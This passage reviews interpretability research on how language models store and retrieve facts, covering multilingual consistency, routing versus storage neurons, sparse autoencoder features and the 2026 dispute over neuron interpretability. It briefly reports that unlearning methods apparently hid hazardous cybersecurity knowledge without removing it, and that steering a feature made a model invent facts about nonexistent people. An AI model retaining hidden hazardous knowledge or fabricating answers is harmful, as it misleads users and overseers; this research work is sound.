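A direct test would suppress the neuron for Ireland under ten wordings of each question and compare how much the probability of the correct answer dropped. Similar drops across the wordings would support the reply. If the probability dropped for only a few wordings, the neuron would have the same problem as the knowledge neurons, even though its activation never changed.

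### Where answers in different languages diverge

Asking a question in another language changes almost every token while keeping the meaning. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used 2,619 facts translated into 17 languages to trace what happens inside language models. They tested LLaMA2-7B on 12 of the languages and the much smaller BLOOM-560M on seven. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the overlap between the facts a model gets right in one and the facts it gets right in the other, so giving the same wrong answer in both doesn't count.

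Like Geva and colleagues, they ranked the vocabulary tokens at each layer, tracking the correct answer in both English and the language of the question. In LLaMA2-7B, both versions began to rise in the ranking around layer 12. From layer 28, the English version fell while the other kept rising. The corresponding layers in BLOOM were 15 and 19. In the middle layers, the vectors for the same question in two languages were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction).

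When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer often still rose in rank in the middle layers, but a wrong answer ranked above it near the final layer. For example, when LLaMA2-7B was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it ranked the English word "Ottawa" highly before answering with the Chinese word for Toronto. It had apparently recalled the fact but failed to express it in Chinese.

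Amplifying an early subject neuron seems a poor remedy for this kind of error. The neuron would act long before the layers where the answer goes wrong. Toronto is also associated with Canada, so a stronger signal for Canada could raise the probability of both cities. Amplification might be more useful for questions where the correct answer's probability never rises in the middle layers.

Wang and colleagues instead bypassed most of the final computation. For each language, they used 25 correctly answered examples per relation to fit a linear function that maps the vector at a late layer (30 in LLaMA2-7B and 21 in BLOOM) to the final layer's vector.

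| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 71.5% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 60.3% |

The explanation is probably incomplete, because the shortcut also helped with questions in English. Accuracy on these rose from 81.4% to 85.1% in LLaMA2-7B and from 46.8% to 58.2% in BLOOM. BLOOM's gain in English was larger than its average gain across all languages. A failed change of language can hardly explain LLaMA2-7B's errors in English, because its middle layers already favour English words. The late layers may harm recall for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues tuned the shortcut's settings for accuracy, apparently without a separate set of test questions, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

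### Copying activations from an English prompt

The language experiment most similar to activating a subject neuron changes only the language of the subject's name. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) kept the sentence "Paris is the capital of" in English but wrote "Paris" in another language. They then compared the model's top answers with those for the all-English sentence, so any difference had to come from the name.

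Ai and colleagues scored every MLP neuron with a version of integrated gradients. When the name was in German or Indonesian, the scores were almost the same as for the English sentence. For Arabic and Tamil, which use other scripts and are less closely related to English, the scores differed slightly and the answers agreed less often. The models therefore seem to use largely the same neurons across languages, with small differences where consistency is worse. The correlation between neuron scores and consistency was only moderate, with coefficients of 0.40 to 0.71, so other factors must matter too.

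To test whether the neurons caused the disagreement, they copied activations from the English run into the run with the Arabic or Tamil name. They did this at every token for selected neurons in four or five layers. The effect depended on the type and size of the model:

| Model type | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (XLM-R) | Little benefit | More consistent |
| Encoder-decoder (mT0) | Little benefit | More consistent |
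| Decoder (Llama 3, 1B and 8B) | More consistent | Little benefit |

The last row is the most relevant to current chatbots, which are also decoders. Restoring the activations produced by the English name helped the 1-billion-parameter model but not the 8-billion-parameter one. The intervention covered many neurons in several layers, and activating a single subject neuron would normally change less. If the larger model's failure is typical, restoring the right activations for a name won't reliably make the model's answers consistent. However, Ai and colleagues chose the layers by hand, and a different selection might have worked better.

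Where copying helped, it only made the answers more like the English ones. Copying enough activations would reproduce the English output exactly, including its mistakes, and the measure does not account for those mistakes.

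## What the neurons do, and whether the neuron is the right unit

Suppose that setting one neuron to zero stops a model from naming Dublin as the capital of Ireland. The neuron may store that fact. It may instead identify Ireland, which gives later layers access to what they store about the country. Or it may route signals in a way that almost every answer depends on, for example by favouring common words over names. To make a model more consistent about Ireland in particular, a developer needs the second kind of neuron, because the first could make only one answer more consistent and the third would change answers about every subject.

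### Storage, access and routing

Storage, access and routing predict different results when experimenters suppress a neuron, activate it, or copy its activation into another prompt:

| | Suppress the neuron | Activate the neuron | Copy its activation into a prompt about Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The model loses Ireland's capital but keeps its currency | "Dublin" becomes more probable | "Dublin" becomes more probable |
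| Access | The model loses many facts about Ireland but few about other countries | The model can answer various questions about Ireland, even if the prompt doesn't name it | The model answers partly as if the question were about Ireland |
| Routing | Answers about all subjects change | Answers about all subjects change | No fact about Ireland carries over |

Suppressing a neuron can't always show whether it stores facts or only gives access to them. A neuron's value vector could push towards "Dublin", "euro" and "Irish" at once, so suppressing a neuron that stored several facts would also affect several answers. To distinguish the two cases, experimenters could activate the neuron while cancelling the MLP updates in the layers above it. Attention heads should still be able to extract the facts if the neuron stores them, but most of the answers should disappear if it only gives access.

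Negative results can mislead too. A neuron may store a fact and still seem unimportant when suppressed, because other neurons can produce the same answer. Copying an access neuron's activation should work at the subject's name but not at the last token, where it comes too late for the layers that look up the subject.

### The case for routing

Balogh (2026) argues in *Darkness Visible* that the search for knowledge neurons finds routing neurons instead. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, and focused on the 3,072 MLP neurons in its last layer. Balogh identified 27 of these with general functions. Five of them, which nearly always fire together, raise the scores of words such as "the", "in" and "and". Others suppress unsuitable words or detect the ends of paragraphs.

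Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Berlin" and "Jupiter". On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt were among the 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons made the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France would not be expected to score highly on a question about a planet.

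Comparison with chance is a weak test here, as Balogh acknowledges, because attribution selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential by definition. The recurrence across prompts is better evidence. It also shows a weakness in Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter, because a neuron that scores highly on every prompt would pass it. Chen, Dejl and Toni's method removes such neurons.

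Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell for only one. If these neurons stored the facts, zeroing them would be expected to lower the probability. Dai and colleagues had found such a fall in BERT.

The sentence "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" illustrates Balogh's explanation. Before the last MLP, the model already favours "moon". The five neurons that promote common words shift its prediction towards "the", and the rest of the layer shifts it back to "moon". Ten of the 12 prompts Balogh traced this way followed the same pattern. Removing the neurons can therefore help the model complete a fact, even though they are useful for ordinary text. Zeroing 20 of the 27 raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 2.1%.

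In a transfer test with five country–capital pairs, Balogh copied the activations of one prompt's top 20 neurons into another prompt. None of the five attempts transferred the fact, and the probability of the source prompt's answer changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Routing predicts this result, but Balogh treats the five attempts as only a consistency check.

The layer's other 3,040 or so neurons did not supply the facts either. When Balogh added up their contributions on 160 factual prompts, the correct answer ranked in the top ten for only 18. It never ranked that high for the 15 questions about capitals, where its median rank was about 15,000. The sum worked best when the context left few possible continuations, as in "300,000 km per", which continues with "second".

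The rise of 8.0 points is puzzling because zeroing a single neuron with a high positive attribution score should lower the answer's probability. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability, or the 20 neurons may have a different effect together than separately. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with high positive scores, so the two experiments may not have zeroed comparable neurons.

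Balogh also concludes that the facts reach the last layer through attention. But the vector entering that layer also contains the output of eleven earlier MLPs, and attention could be carrying information that those MLPs supplied at the subject's name. Balogh accepts Geva and colleagues' finding that middle-layer MLPs promote correct attributes, and found no comparable routing structure outside the last layer. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust attribution near the output of this small model, but it provides little evidence about neurons in early layers.

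Balogh leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts or route signals. Dai and colleagues' figures count against general routing, because facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the same few neurons recurred whatever the question was about. BERT's neurons could still route signals for a single relation, such as "capital of", because facts with the same relation shared more neurons.

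### Why a subject neuron looks like an access point

When Yona and colleagues suppressed subject neurons, they found cases, such as Troy, where the model lost facts about one subject but could still recall facts about another. General routing doesn't predict such selective damage. If a neuron favours common words over names, zeroing it should affect answers about France and Ireland about equally. If it gives the model access to facts about Ireland, zeroing it should harm only the answers about Ireland. Activating it should also be able to stand in for a missing name, which is the idea behind Yona and colleagues' injections at a placeholder.

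How selective a neuron looks depends on which subject is used for comparison. A neuron that the model needs for every country could look selective if the experimenters checked only that the model still knew facts about a film. A stricter test would compare Ireland with Scotland, or Troy with Helen of Troy, whose names led the search to the same neuron.

Storage is harder to rule out, but it is less likely because most of the neurons are in the first few layers of Qwen2.5-7B. If Qwen builds up a subject's attributes gradually, as the GPT models did, a neuron in layer 1 or 2 acts before most of the attributes are present.

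A model can also lose access to knowledge that it still stores. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous information about cybersecurity and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, a model that stops answering questions about Ireland when one neuron is turned off may still store every fact it learned about the country.

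### Features instead of neurons

A neuron that gives access to a model's knowledge about Ireland may also respond to something unrelated, so amplifying it could disturb other answers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

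Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list. Each position in the list is a feature. If the signal for Ireland is spread over 50 neurons, one feature might capture all of it, so amplifying that feature would strengthen the signal without amplifying whatever else the 50 neurons represent.

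*The Knowledge Microscope* compared features with knowledge neurons in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2, using the same collection of facts as Dai and colleagues. The researchers removed features or neurons and measured the fall in the correct answer's probability as a share of its original value. They also had GPT-4o-mini predict each unit's activations and scored the unit by how well the predictions correlated with the real ones. The figures for neurons below are calculated from the ratios in the paper:

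| | Features of the residual stream after the MLP | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability, all selected units removed | about 85% | about 45% |
| Fall in probability, one unit removed | about 60% | about 20% |
| Average interpretability score | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |

The comparison in the table gives features an advantage, because the residual stream contains the combined output of all the layers so far. A feature taken from it can represent something that many layers contributed to, while a neuron belongs to one layer. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison with neurons. Their effect was only about a tenth smaller than the effect in the first row of the table, so they also did much better than neurons.

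The way the researchers removed features may also inflate the effect. They set a feature to zero, rebuilt the activations without it, and put the rebuilt version into the model. Rebuilding is imperfect, so it could lower the answer's probability even with every feature in place, while zeroing a neuron avoids this problem because it requires no rebuilding.

The researchers also tested how specific the features were. They selected the features associated with facts about five relations, then ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share about those relations from 0% to 100%. The features were mostly inactive at 0% and became more active as the share rose. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their average activation changed little. However, the test varied relations rather than subjects, so a feature that responded to every question about an employer would pass. The result therefore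 doesn't show that the autoencoders had found a feature for Ireland.

The erasure experiments are closer to the question of consistency. The researchers used features to erase private information, such as a made-up person's social security number. They report that this carried over to reworded questions better than erasing with neurons did, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. This suggests that features generalise better across wordings, but retrieving a fact under every wording is a different task from removing it.

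In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma-2 that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a subject. Some activate for known names and others for unknown ones. Strengthening the feature for unknown subjects made the chat version decline questions it could otherwise answer. Strengthening the feature for known subjects made the model invent facts about people who don't exist.

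These features apply to many subjects, so they are closer to routing than to access. They also show how a model could become more willing to answer without becoming more accurate. Amplifying the neuron for an obscure town might raise consistency by replacing "I don't know" with the same invented answer each time. To detect this, experimenters would have to count refusals separately and include subjects the model knows nothing about.

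Researchers have not fully explained how a model looks up a fact, whether in terms of neurons or features. In *Fact Finding*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain neuron by neuron how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to early MLP layers but could not say how the individual neurons combined to produce it. *Knowledge Localization* found no fixed set of neurons for most facts. Both results are consistent with one neuron helping to identify a subject while many others supply its attributes, but also with no single neuron having a clear role.

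### The 2026 dispute over neurons

The case for features depends on neurons being hard to interpret, which several researchers challenged in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that researchers had misread the standard evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

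A neuron can have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, because a positive activation adds the neuron's value vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it. Each sign is called a "neuron pole." From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

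The share with one main job is higher when counting poles than when counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even these could have two jobs in total. The sign also matters when activating subject neurons, because injecting a positive value into a neuron that the stability score selected for its negative activation would activate the wrong pole.

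Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to gradual generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of pointed shapes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

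Two of Cammarata's examples are close to subject neurons. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Amplifying the Titanic neuron during a question about steam engines would strengthen a signal for the Titanic. Amplifying it only when the question names the ship would avoid this, but the stronger signal could still bring in related subjects.

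Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations the auditors count and on what they accept as one job. A project he started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023, but that figure comes from GPT-2 XL, so the two aren't directly comparable. A better comparison is his new estimate, reported in Hindustan Times, that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The increase from 1.7% is still large, though it reflects a different standard of judgement as well as better tools.

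Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected mainly to the definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, found several of its examples still polysemantic, and did not consider it a significant update for the field. Hindustan Times reports his further objection that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something else in combination with other neurons. This applies directly to amplification, because a neuron that responds only to Ireland could still have different effects in different questions.

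Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They wrote a short description of each neuron and used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test for a subject neuron because a passage about Ireland rarely resembles random text. A passage about Scotland would be a harder comparison.

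In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The strongest activations in those blocks therefore contribute most to the model's predictions on average. But an average over ordinary text can hide damage to rare facts. If recalling the capital of a small province depends on weak activations, the model could lose that fact with almost no change in its average loss.

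That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may have clearer neurons, but researchers still have to account for more of them in each answer.

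A neuron can also appear to have one function or several, depending on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but in both the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

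This kind of neuron is easy to interpret but a poor target for keeping answers about one subject consistent, because amplifying it would promote "John" wherever it fired. It resembles the value neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found near the output. A subject neuron must respond to the right subject and have a clear effect, but counting neurons with one output measures only the effect.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This seems to conflict with Yona and colleagues' finding that suppressing a single neuron can remove facts about a subject. Single neurons with this effect may be exceptions, or early access may depend on fewer neurons than the later steps do. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could suppress Ireland's neuron and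 measure which of the later, fact-related neurons become less active.
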